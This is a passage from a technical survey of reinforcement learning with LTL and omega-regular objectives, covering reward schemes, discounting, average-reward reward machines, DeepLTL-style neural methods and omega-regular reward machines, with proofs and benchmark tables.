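To see why, compare a policy that is certain to have an accepting transition at every tenth step with one that has them at every step in half of its runs and never in the other half. Let each accepting transition earn $1-\gamma_B$, so that an accepting transition at every step is worth 1 in total. The unreliable policy is then worth 0.5. The reliable policy is worth only about 0.10 if $\gamma$ and $\gamma_B$ are both 0.99, but about 0.92 if $\gamma$ is raised to 0.9999 and $\gamma_B$ stays the same.

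### What happens in Q-learning

After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the action's value towards the reward just earned plus the best estimate at the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

Q-learning converges if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the learning rate $\alpha$ decreases suitably. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can fail without discounting. Suppose one action, waiting, leaves the agent in the same state and earns no reward. The update for waiting uses the highest estimate in that state, which is at least the estimate for waiting itself, so that estimate can rise but never fall. After a lucky series of early rewards, it can end up close to 1 and stay there, although the true value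 in the paper's example is below 0.75.

A discount factor slightly below 1 restores convergence, and for every finite MDP some factor is close enough to 1 to leave an optimal policy for the undiscounted reward. The general bound on how close is extreme, however. For $n$ states and transition probabilities that are fractions with numerators and denominators of at most $M$, it is

$$1 - \frac{1}{(n!)^2\, 2^{2n+3} M^{2n^2}}.$$

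With two states and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, this differs from 1 by about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. Hahn and colleagues used 0.99999 in their experiments and found that lower factors gave very similar results.

These experiments compared four reward schemes on 11 small problems, with 207,900 training runs in all. The aim was to find the settings that reached a good policy fastest for each problem and scheme. The table gives the times in seconds for four of the problems, counting only settings that came within 1% of the best probability of success. The scheme in the fifth column is equivalent to that of Bozkurt and colleagues once Q-learning adds its own discount.

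| Problem | States in the product | 1 at the end of the run | 1 each time, run may end | 1, $\zeta$, $\zeta^2$, … | 1 each time, run never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 75 | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| Frozen lake (large) | 192 | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| Windy grid with random moves | 260 | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| Traffic network | 462 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.11 |

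Giving one reward at the end and giving shrinking rewards performed about equally well overall, and each was faster on some problems. Giving a reward of 1 each time, while the run may end, did worse, although its rewards come earlier. The total reward under this scheme varies a lot from run to run, and Q-learning overestimated its value by a factor of up to about 3.5.

The last column shows the scheme that gives the risky route a higher reward in the earlier example. The agent still learned the safe route in the experiment because Q-learning had not yet converged to the policy with the highest reward. A good result in a short experiment therefore doesn't show that a reward scheme is correct.

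### One neural network for many formulas

Tables of Q-values work for a few hundred states and one formula at a time. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a single neural network to follow formulas that were not used in training, in environments including continuous ones. The method translates a new formula into a limit-deterministic automaton and searches it for paths that lead to a cycle with an accepting state. Each path becomes a sequence of steps of the form "reach this while avoiding that". The network estimates the value of each sequence from the current state, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimate. A jump in the automaton is an extra action, as in the product MDP.

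During training, the agent gets random sequences of this kind, starting with short ones. It earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for reaching something it should avoid. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they want the agent to finish quickly, and they accept that the resulting policy may not have the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

They could have discounted only at accepting states, a scheme they take from Cameron Voloshin and colleagues. The probability of success then falls short of the best possible by at most

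$$2\log(1/\gamma)\cdot \sup_\pi O_\pi,$$

where $O_\pi$ is the expected number of visits to accepting states on runs that fail. For policy A this number is 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is therefore at least 2, which is useless for a difference between probabilities, and it takes a factor of about 0.9999 to bring policy A's contribution down to 0.02.

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 complex formulas that an agent can satisfy in finite time. The environments were a 7-by-7 grid of letters (LetterWorld), a simulated robot among coloured zones (ZoneEnv) and a continuous plane with overlapping regions (FlatWorld). DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 0.86 to 1.00. The first baseline, LTL2Action, feeds the formula's syntax tree to a network and had rates from 0.07 to 1.00. The second, GCRL-LTL, learns to reach single targets and plans over the automaton, and its rates ranged from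 0 to 1.00. In ZoneEnv, GCRL-LTL's success rates were only slightly lower than DeepLTL's, but it took about 30 to 70 percent more steps on most tasks.

For requirements such as $\mathsf{GF}\,\textit{blue} \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,\textit{green}$, the DeepLTL evaluation counted how many times the agent completed the cycle of visiting blue and green in an episode. DeepLTL completed more cycles than GCRL-LTL on all six tasks, for example 17.8 against 6.7 on one LetterWorld task. These counts measure how fast an agent repeats the cycle within a finite episode.

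Two later methods changed how the network represents the task. DeepLTL represents each step as the set of all truth assignments to the propositions that would satisfy it. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) presents StructLTL, which replaces these sets with Boolean formulas built from the automaton's transitions. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which gives the network only the next subgoal. Guo and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes mainly from the many combinations of propositions, and less from the structure of the formula. Where possible, they also reduce the agent's observations to what is relevant to the current subgoal.

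Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, reimplemented six methods in one framework and compared them on the same tasks, with 10 independently trained policies per method and 512 episodes per formula. The success rates on finite tasks were:

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | – |
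| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| GenZ-LTL, reduced observations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

DeepLTL's lead over GCRL-LTL disappears on these tasks. GCRL-LTL also completed more cycles than DeepLTL on the infinite tasks, with 8.0 against 5.3 in LetterWorld and 5.7 against 3.0 in ZoneEnv. The new implementations matched the original programs' success rates in ZoneEnv to within about one percentage point, so the choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. DeepLTL did better when the agent had to reach a zone and stay there, with about 540 visits to accepting states per episode in ZoneEnv against about 30 for GCRL-LTL. The methods that did best on such tasks, which have the form $\mathsf{FG}$, handle the automaton's nondeterminism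 explicitly.

An agent that sees one subgoal at a time can also make an early choice that prevents it from completing a later step. Jackermeier and colleagues built an environment in which the agent must first choose one of two conveyor belts and then stay on it. Both belts pass all the early targets, but the last target may be reachable from only one of them. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL, which see one subgoal at a time, succeeded half the time, no better than always taking the same belt. The methods that give the network the whole task generally kept high success rates with up to 32 targets. In a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple zone removes all green ones, StructLTL succeeded in 92.7% of episodes, DeepLTL in 83.6% and GenZ-LTL in 70.0%. SemLTL also gives the network the whole task but reached only 67.5%, so providing that information doesn't guarantee that the network learns to use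 it.

The number of propositions is still a serious limit. Jackermeier and colleagues trained each method on the robot arm with increasing numbers of propositions and tested it on the same tasks each time. GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of their success rate by 11 propositions, and StructLTL got much worse beyond 9. Only GenZ-LTL with reduced observations was unaffected, but a person must design the reduction for each environment. All six methods also need a labelling function that correctly reports which propositions are true.

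## Average reward, memory and "infinitely often"

The reward schemes for Büchi automata each contain a parameter, such as $\zeta$ or a discount factor, whose safe value depends on unknown transition probabilities. Average reward needs no discount factor, so a finish after a million steps counts as much as a finish after ten, and the argument against discounted reward does not apply to it. But average reward does not depend on what happens in any finite part of the run, and only a reward machine with enough memory can compensate for this.

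### Reachability and safety with two states

For reachability, Alur and colleagues prove that two machine states are enough. In $u_0$, the machine outputs 0 at every step until the run reaches the target. It then moves to $u_1$ and outputs 1 forever. If the run reaches the target at step $T$, the average reward over the first $t$ steps is roughly

$$\frac{t-T}{t} = 1 - \frac{T}{t},$$

which tends to 1 as $t$ grows, however large $T$ is. If the run never reaches the target, the average stays at 0. A policy's average reward therefore equals its probability of reaching the target, in every MDP. For safety, the machine outputs 1 until something bad happens and 0 forever after.

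In the toy race, this machine gives the circling policy an average reward of 0 and the lap-first and racing policies an average of 1. The original points gave the circling and lap-first policies the same average. The machine gives them different averages because its state records which boat has crossed the line.

An agent that maximises this average also declines the gamble that the discounted agent wrongly chose. The gamble has a 0.9 chance of finishing at once, so its expected average reward is 0.9. The alternative has only a 0.005 chance of finishing at each step, but it is certain to finish eventually, so its average reward is 1. Its expected running average is still about 0.80 after 1,000 steps, and passes 0.9 only after about 2,000.

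### Why labels are not enough for "infinitely often"

No such machine exists for $\mathsf{GF}\,b$ if its only input is the label of each state. Alur and colleagues call such a machine abstract because it does not refer to the states or actions of a particular MDP. The obvious candidate outputs 1 when $b$ holds and 0 otherwise. A run with $b$ at every thousandth step satisfies the requirement but averages 0.001, almost the same as a run without $b$. The agent would prefer a 2% chance of a run with $b$ at every step and a 98% chance of a run without $b$, because the expected average is 0.02.

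With more memory, the same problem occurs at longer gaps between $b$s. A machine with 1,000 states can output 1 at each $b$ and for the next 999 steps, so the run with $b$ at every thousandth step averages 1. But a run with $b$ at every 100,000th step averages 0.01, so the agent again prefers the 2% chance.

The proof shows that every labels-only machine fails when the gaps between occurrences of $b$ are long enough. Assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If every label contains $b$, or if none does, the machine eventually repeats a state and goes round a cycle from then on. Every cycle with $b$ at each step must have a higher average reward than every cycle without $b$, because an agent might have to choose between a run that leads to the first kind and a run that leads to the second. The machine has only finitely many such cycles that don't repeat a state along the way, so the averages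 differ by at least some $\varepsilon > 0$.

Now take a set of machine states that no label leads out of, and in which every state can lead to every other. It contains a cycle without $b$, of some length $k$ and average reward $r$. From a state on this cycle, a label with $b$ followed by suitable further labels leads back to the same state. Let this detour take $k'$ steps. An environment can produce the $b$-free cycle $m$ times, then the detour once, and repeat this forever. The run then contains $b$ infinitely often, but its average reward is at most

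$$r + \frac{k'}{mk+k'},$$

because the detour earns at most 1 per step. For large enough $m$, this is at least $\varepsilon/2$ below the average of any cycle with $b$ at every step.

The last step resembles the four-state proof for discounted reward. With probability $p$, one action leads to a run with $b$ at every step, and otherwise it leads to a dead end without $b$. The other action leads to the run in which $b$ is rare. If $p$ is close enough to 1, the first action has the higher average reward, although it satisfies the requirement with probability $p$ and the other action does so with probability 1.

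*Probabilistic Weighted Automata* (2009) contains a related result that no nondeterministic automaton that averages numerical weights can give the value 1 to every sequence with infinitely many $a$'s and 0 to every other sequence. Alur and colleagues consider only deterministic machines, but they set a weaker condition. The average need not equal the truth value, as long as the policies that maximize it are also the best for the original task.

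Their proof starts from a fixed machine and then constructs an environment in which that machine fails. They left open whether a designer could build a different machine for each environment, with access to the environment's states and actions as well as its labels.

### Exactly one visit to the petrol station

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, answer this question. They first show that the machine needs memory even if the designer knows the environment completely. In their example, a car is on the road and can stay there or drive to a petrol station, from which it returns to the road. To save time and petrol, it should visit the station exactly once. If $p$ marks a visit, the formula is

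$$\neg p\;\mathsf{U}\;(p \wedge \mathsf{XG}\,\neg p).$$

Every successful run stays on the road for some time, visits the station once, and then stays on the road forever. Its average reward is therefore the reward for one step of staying on the road, which is also the average reward of a car that never visits the station. So a reward that depends only on the latest step cannot make one visit optimal without making zero visits optimal too. The example has no randomness, so knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help.

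A reward machine with three states solves the problem by tracking whether the car has made no visits, one visit, or more than one. Only a car that makes exactly one visit gets an average reward of 1.

In this example, the reward fails because an early event decides whether the run is acceptable. An appendix shows that rewards without memory can also fail when no finite beginning of the run affects whether it is acceptable. Its example requires the agent to visit either of two marked states infinitely often. One action leads with probability $p_1$ to a marked state where the agent remains. The other action keeps the agent waiting with probability $p_2$, and otherwise takes it through the second marked state and back.

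If $p_1 = p_2 = 1$, waiting never leads to another state, so a step of waiting must earn less than a step in the first marked state. If both probabilities are slightly below 1, waiting is the only choice certain to succeed, but nearly all steps under that choice still earn the lower reward, so the agent chooses the other action. Here the designer doesn't know whether waiting can ever lead to the second marked state, and a reward based only on the latest step cannot depend on whether waiting has led there before.

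### Rewarding one way to succeed

With enough memory, average reward can express every omega-regular requirement. Le and colleagues assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. They form the product of the MDP with a deterministic Rabin automaton, where success again means settling in an accepting end component.

Outputting 1 at every step in an accepting end component does not guarantee that the task is satisfied. If the toy boat has to cross the line infinitely often, the lagoon, the channel and the line together form an accepting end component. A boat that circled in the lagoon forever would then earn 1 at every step without crossing the line.

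Le and colleagues avoid this with *accepting simple end components*, which allow only one action in each state. An agent that takes only these actions visits every state of the component infinitely often, with probability 1. The boat's actions are to leave the lagoon, race through the channel and continue from the line.

Every accepting end component contains a simple one. If a state has two permitted actions, the designer keeps one that starts a path to an accepting state without returning to the current state, then deletes the other action and any states the agent can no longer reach. The remainder is a smaller accepting end component, so the designer can repeat these steps until each state has one action.

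The designer next lists simple components until the list covers every product state that belongs to any of them. This takes at most one component per product state. Where listed components overlap, the earliest one on the list determines the prescribed action. The reward machine consists of the Rabin automaton plus one extra state, $\bot$, and works as follows:

- In a product state on the list, it outputs 1.
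- In any other product state, it outputs 0.
- If the agent deviates from the prescribed action in a listed state, the machine moves to $\bot$ and outputs 0 forever.

A racing boat now earns 1 at every step, including steps in the lagoon and the channel. It would earn the same if its chance of getting through the channel were 0.001 instead of 0.8. How often the boat crosses the line, which caused the trouble for labels-only machines, no longer affects its reward. A boat that circles earns 1 at its first step and 0 from then on, so its long-run average is 0.

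Let $J_{\text{avg}}(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward and $J(\pi)$ its probability of satisfying the requirement. The proof establishes that

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) \le J(\pi) \;\text{ for every } \pi, \qquad \max_\pi J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \max_\pi J(\pi).$$

The inequality holds because each run's average reward is either 0 or 1, and a run that averages 1 must eventually take only the prescribed actions of one component. For the equality, we can change any policy to follow the prescribed actions as soon as it reaches a listed state. Almost every run that satisfied the requirement under the old policy reaches such a state, so the new policy's average reward is at least the old policy's probability of success.

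A policy with the best average reward therefore also has the best probability of success. An approximate solution works too, because a policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is within 0.01 of the best probability.

However, the translation doesn't rank all policies correctly. A boat that circles once and then races forever crosses the line infinitely often with probability 1, but that one circle sends the machine to $\bot$, and the boat's average reward is 0. An optimality-preserving translation can still make such mistakes.

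### When the designer does not know the possible transitions

Without a list of possible transitions, the designer can't find the simple components in advance. Le and colleagues therefore let the machine record the transitions as they occur. Its state becomes a triple

$$(q, f, E),$$

where $q$ is the state of the Rabin automaton, $E$ the set of product transitions that have occurred so far, and $f$ a flag that is either $\top$ or $\bot$. For each possible $E$, the designer works out the accepting simple end components as if $E$ contained all the transitions there are. The machine outputs 1 if the flag is $\top$ and the current state lies in one of these components. A deviation from the prescribed action sets the flag to $\bot$, but any new transition sets it back to $\top$, because the components may have changed.

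Suppose the boat leaves the lagoon, crosses the line and continues into the channel. The record now contains a loop between the channel and the line with no known exit, so the boat begins to earn 1 per step. A few laps later, the current sweeps it back into the lagoon for the first time. This transition is an exit from the loop, but once it is in the record, all three states form a simple component, so the rewards continue.

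In another environment, the unknown exit might have led onto the rocks, and the boat would have earned rewards on a run that fails. But if the agent keeps using the same actions in the same states, every transition those actions can cause will, with probability 1, eventually occur. The record can grow only a finite number of times, so after some point the rewards are correct, and the earlier errors don't affect the average.

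This translation has no parameter like $\zeta$ that depends on the transition probabilities, but it needs a lot of memory because the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of transitions. Even the toy race has 12 conceivable transitions (four state-action pairs with three possible next positions each) and so 4,096 possible records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, three machine states are enough. Le and colleagues also use their translation to prove that an agent can learn optimal policies for omega-regular requirements in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) identifies this as the only known earlier convergence result for LTL.

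### Why the two theorems do not conflict

Alur and colleagues prove that no labels-only machine can express "infinitely often". Le and colleagues construct a reward machine that can, because it receives the states and actions themselves. Suppose that $b$ holds in one state of a loop of 1,000 states. A labels-only machine receives 999 identical labels between one $b$ and the next. Once the record kept by Le and colleagues' machine contains the whole loop, the machine outputs 1 at every step, including the 999 without $b$.

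Alur and colleagues also require one machine to work for every MDP, so once the machine is fixed, they can choose a loop that is too long for it. Le and colleagues build a new machine for each set of states and actions, and a longer loop leads to a larger machine. Neither kind of machine depends on the transition probabilities.

### Requirements that a bad start cannot spoil

Even with a correct translation, we still need an algorithm that can maximise average reward. The standard model-free algorithms generally require a *communicating* MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Adding a reward machine often removes this property. In the petrol example, once the car has visited the station twice, the count can never return to one. The usual remedy is restarting the environment from time to time, but this may not be possible with a robot or an industrial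 process.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, show how to learn from a single uninterrupted run. The article extends *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 conference paper by the same group. They assume that the environment is communicating and that the requirement is an *absolute liveness* property. This means that some run satisfies it, and that a satisfying run still satisfies it after any finite beginning is put in front. In LTL, a satisfiable formula $\varphi$ has this property exactly when

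$$\varphi \equiv \mathsf{F}\varphi.$$

The formulas $\mathsf{F}\,a$, $\mathsf{GF}\,a$ and $\mathsf{FG}\,a$ are absolute liveness properties. Ordinary liveness is a weaker condition. For example, $a \vee \mathsf{F}\,b$ is a liveness property, because $b$ can always happen later. But a run may satisfy it only because $a$ holds at the first step, and adding a new first step without $a$ or $b$ then makes the run violate it. "Visit the petrol station exactly once" is not an absolute liveness property either, since adding a visit at the start violates it. Placing $\mathsf{F}$ in front of any satisfiable formula produces an absolute liveness property, but often one much weaker than the original formula. For example, "eventually, exactly one more visit" allows any finite number of visits above zero.

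In a communicating MDP, the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness property is always 0 or 1. If success is possible at all, the agent can reach a suitable end component from any state, whatever it did earlier. The counterexample from Alur and colleagues depends on a dead end, which a communicating MDP cannot have. A reward of 1 for each accepting transition can then work, because the agent doesn't have to weigh frequent accepting transitions against a risk of permanent failure.

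The automaton can still create dead ends of its own. For $\mathsf{FG}\,a \vee \mathsf{FG}\,\neg a$, the agent has to guess whether $a$ or $\neg a$ will eventually hold forever, and the automaton cannot recover from a wrong guess. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its start state and leaves the environment unchanged. Each reset gives a negative reward $c$. The agent can then reach any product state by steering the environment to its initial state, resetting the automaton and continuing from there. A run with finitely many resets satisfies the requirement if the part after the last reset does, because the earlier part is only a finite prefix.

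The reset penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. Suppose a boat must either stay in calm water from some point on or pass a buoy infinitely often. One route violates this requirement by repeating 99 calm steps followed by a rough one. Another is always rough but passes the buoy every tenth step. On the first route, the agent can guess that the water will stay calm, earn 1 on 98 steps, reset after the rough step and guess again. With a reset reward of $c = -1$, this averages about 0.96, compared with 0.1 for the buoy route. A penalty of more than about 88 gives the buoy route the higher average.

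Kazemi and colleagues prove that a sufficient penalty exists for every communicating MDP. Their bound is $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the long-run frequency of resets among positional policies that never stop resetting. This frequency depends on the transition probabilities, so the method still has a parameter that the designer can't compute in advance. However, its reward machine has no more states than the automaton.

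The guarantee covers only policies that are positional in the product. For $\mathsf{FG}\,a$, an agent with unlimited memory could see $a$ once before leaving and resetting, then twice, then three times, and so on. The resets become so rare that the agent gets the same average reward as one that stays with $a$ forever. But it leaves $a$ infinitely often, so it violates the requirement.

### Learning without restarts

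For learning, Kazemi and colleagues use an existing algorithm, differential Q-learning. It replaces the discount factor with a running estimate $\bar r$ of the best average reward. After each step, it computes the error

$$\delta = r - \bar r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$ and $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\bar r$, where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. An action's value thus measures how much more the agent earns after it than the long-run average. With a suitable $c$, the algorithm converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement. For average-reward Q-learning with hierarchical reward machines, *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) gives the first bounds on the speed of convergence. The expected error after $k$ updates shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

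Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with the $\zeta$ scheme of Hahn and colleagues and the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues on ten benchmark problems, without restarting the environment. For each method and problem, they tried 200 random combinations of settings, training for 10 million steps with each. On many problems, no combination worked for the older methods. On every problem, at least one combination for the average-reward method produced a policy with success probability 1. One success in 200 would be enough for this result, so it doesn't show that the method was easy to tune.

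To explain the failures, Kazemi and colleagues point to products that are not communicating, in which a single run may never explore all the relevant states and actions. The choice of $\zeta$ is an unlikely cause, because some policy succeeds with probability 1 on each problem, and so every value of $\zeta$ gives the right optimal policies in theory.

In a second comparison, they allowed the older methods to restart and tuned all three by hand to learn as fast as possible. They used a model checker to verify that the learned policies were optimal. The table gives average learning times in seconds for six of the ten problems.

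| Problem | States in the product | Average reward, no restarts | Hahn and colleagues, restarts | Bozkurt and colleagues, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake (small) | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| 5-by-5 grid | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Frozen lake (large) | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| Adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| Double grid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| Busy ring (large) | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

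The average-reward method was the fastest on three of the ten problems and tied on a fourth. On the double grid, it took about five times as long as the fastest method. An agent without restarts has to learn to find its own way back after every mistake. A reset penalty of 1 was enough on eight of the problems, but the penalty was 2 on the double grid and 150 on the adverse problem.

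## Omega-regular reward machines: satisfy the requirement first, then maximise reward

With the translations above, an agent learns to satisfy a requirement but has no reason to collect points. Hahn and colleagues combine the two goals in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*. Their main example is a robot on the office grid from the coffee task.

The robot must repeatedly visit the four corner rooms A, B, C and D in that order. A reward machine tracks which room is due next and outputs a reward of 1 at the end of each round. An electrical wire hangs across the passage between A and B. The robot can avoid it by walking from A through D and C to B, then returning the same way. It can also try to repair the wire, which permanently opens the direct route from A to B but disables the robot with probability 1/5.

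Suppose neighbouring rooms are 8 steps apart, so a safe round takes 48 steps and a short one takes 32. With a discount factor of 0.99, safe patrolling is worth about 1.61. The short circuit is worth about 2.64 if the repair works, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2.64, or about 2.11. The robot therefore takes the gamble. A larger discount factor wouldn't change this choice, because the average reward per step is also higher with the gamble (0.8/32 = 0.025) than without it (1/48, or about 0.021).

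Hahn and colleagues keep the machine and its rewards, and mark the state that completes a round as accepting. The robot must now maximise the probability of visiting that state infinitely often, and it uses rewards only to choose among the policies that achieve this maximum. Safe patrolling succeeds with probability 1 and the gamble with probability 0.8, so the robot avoids the wire.

They attribute the original failure to the difference between maximising expected reward and maximising the probability that the reward is positive. Their requirement is stricter than earning a positive reward. A robot that makes one safe round and then tries the repair is certain to earn a positive reward, but it patrols forever with probability only 0.8.

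### One machine for both goals

An omega-regular reward machine is a Büchi automaton with a reward on each transition:

$$\mathcal{R} = (\Sigma, U, u_0, \delta, \rho, F).$$

$\Sigma$ is the set of labels, $U$ the set of machine states and $u_0$ the start state. $\delta$ lists the transitions that each label allows, $\rho$ gives their rewards, and $F$ is the set of accepting transitions. The machine is an ordinary Büchi automaton if all rewards are 0, and an ordinary reward machine if all transitions are accepting and every label allows a transition.

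In the product with the environment, let $J(\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ takes accepting transitions infinitely often, and $V(\pi)$ its expected discounted reward. The discount factor is $\lambda$ here, because Q-learning will need a separate $\gamma$. The value of the task is

$$V^* = \sup\Big\{ V(\pi) \;:\; J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') \Big\}.$$

This is a lexicographic objective. No number of points can make up for even a slightly lower probability of success.

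The machine may allow several transitions for the same label, and the agent then chooses among them. $J$ is therefore the true probability of satisfying the requirement only if the automaton is good for MDPs, which the definition does not require. Even among suitable automata, the choice of automaton can determine whether learning succeeds. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) compares two automata for $\mathsf{FG}\,x \vee \mathsf{GF}\,y$ in an environment that randomly sends the agent down one of two long chains of states. On one chain the agent sees many $x$s at first but only $y$s later, and on the other the order is reversed. After 2,000 episodes, Q-learning with one automaton reliably found a policy that always succeeds. With the other, the agent could commit to "$x$ forever" too early, and most of the learned policies succeeded half the time.

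Hahn and colleagues describe their 2023 work as the first to combine general omega-regular requirements with discounted rewards in model-free learning. However, *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021), by Alper Kamil Bozkurt, Yu Wang and Miroslav Pajic, had already ranked safety first, an LTL task second and discounted reward third. If the safety condition always holds, this ranking puts any LTL task ahead of reward, as Hahn and colleagues do. Their work extends this order to all omega-regular requirements and puts the requirement and the rewards into a single machine.

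### Why there may be no best policy

Suppose the boat earns 1 point for each step of circling and can leave the lagoon and finish whenever it likes, for no points. With $\lambda = 0.99$, circling for $k$ steps and then finishing earns

$$100\,(1 - 0.99^k).$$

Circling for 100 steps before finishing earns 63.4 points, and circling for 459 steps earns 99.01. One more step always earns slightly more, so no finishing policy is optimal. Circling forever earns the full 100 but violates the requirement. The optimal value $V^*$ is 100 because finishing policies can get arbitrarily close to it, but no policy that satisfies the requirement attains it, with or without memory. Hahn and colleagues prove that the optimal value can be unattainable using an agent that writes an endless string of letters, earns 1 for each $a$ and nothing for each $b$, and must write infinitely many $b$s.

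An algorithm can still look for a policy within some $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$. The method guarantees that the boat finishes, but not that it finishes soon, and the smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the later it finishes. If the boat fixes the number of steps in advance, it has to circle for at least 459 steps to come within 1 point, and each further factor of ten in accuracy adds about 229.

The follow-up paper *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) calls policies that postpone the requirement "seldom practically satisfactory". In its example, a robot has to visit a clean and a dirty laboratory infinitely often and pay a decontamination fee in between. If the robot earned nothing for these visits, it would put them off to avoid the fee. The paper therefore gives it a reward larger than the fee for each trip from the clean laboratory to the dirty one, so that it no longer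 benefits from delay.

For the boat, the equivalent is a finishing bonus above 100. A designer who wants a prompt finish therefore still has to choose a bonus, but with the requirement in place, a bonus that is too small makes the boat finish late rather than not at all.

Kazemi and colleagues give a two-state example where the second goal is to maximise average reward. The agent must visit state $a$ infinitely often and earns 1 for each step it stays in the other state. If it stays there for $k$ steps between visits, its average reward is $k/(k+2)$, because the trip to $a$ and back takes two steps. A policy that stays for one step, then two, then three, and so on has an average reward of 1 and still visits $a$ infinitely often. An optimal policy therefore exists, but it needs unlimited memory.

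The reward machine for this problem adds one bit to the automaton state. While the bit is 0, the agent receives the ordinary rewards. At each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability $\beta$, and the agent then receives less than the lowest ordinary reward at every step until it takes an accepting transition, which sets the bit back to 0. If $\beta$ is small enough and the penalty for resets is large enough, the policy with the best average reward satisfies the requirement and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible ordinary reward. Lowering $\beta$ towards 0 during the run then gives an exactly optimal policy. As before, the environment must be communicating and the requirement must be an absolute liveness property. On seven small problems, whose products had 8 to 896 states, the learned policies satisfied the requirement with probability 1, and their average rewards were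 within about 0.1 of the optimum.

### If the transition probabilities are known

Under discounting, Hahn and colleagues first compute $p_q$, the best probability of success from each product state $q$. A graph search finds the states where it is 1. It deletes every state with no path to an accepting transition, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, then every state left without actions, and starts again until nothing changes. The states that remain are those from which the agent can succeed with probability 1. For the others, a linear program finds the smallest non-negative numbers that satisfy

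$$p_q \ge p_{(q,a)} = \sum_{q'} P(q,a,q')\,p_{q'} \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

They then remove every action with $p_{(q,a)} < p_q$, because taking it would lower the chance of success. In the office, this removes the repair, which has a value of 0.8 in a state whose best value is 1. In the lagoon, the rule would remove a shortcut with a 1% risk of hitting the rocks, however many points it offered. The rule would not remove circling, because a boat that has circled once can still finish with probability 1.

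A second linear program finds the best discounted reward that the remaining actions allow:

$$v_q \ge \sum_{q'} P(q,a,q')\big(\rho(q,a,q') + \lambda v_{q'}\big) \quad \text{for every remaining action } a,$$

again with the $v_q$ as small as possible. For the boat, the solution is to circle forever, at a value of 100, which violates the requirement. So the agent follows this reward policy for $k$ steps and then switches for good to a policy that maximises the probability of success. The switch costs no success, however large $k$ is. Every remaining action keeps the expected value of $p$ unchanged, so after $k$ steps the agent's chance is, on average, as good as at the start. The loss of points shrinks in proportion to $\lambda^k$.

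Instead of using a counter, the agent can switch with a small probability at every step. If that probability is 0.0001, the boat earns about 99.01 points, the same as when it circles for 459 steps, but it takes about 10,000 steps on average to leave the lagoon.

If the requirement is a pure safety property, no switch is necessary, because only liveness requirements can be put off. After any number of steps with the remaining actions, the probability of not yet having violated the requirement is at least the original $p_q$, and this also holds in the limit. The policy from the second linear program is therefore optimal for both goals.

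### Two copies of the product

If the transition probabilities are unknown, Hahn and colleagues build the switch into the training environment. They make two copies of the product and add a final state $t$. The agent starts in copy 0, where it receives the machine's rewards without discounting. At each step it moves to copy 1 with a fixed probability and cannot return. In copy 1, each accepting transition ends the run in $t$ with probability $1-\zeta$, as in the scheme for a single requirement. The agent's only reward in copy 1 is $f$, which it receives when the run ends.

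The copies exist only in the program that gives the rewards, and the environment is unchanged. At each step, the program randomly determines whether the agent is still in copy 0.

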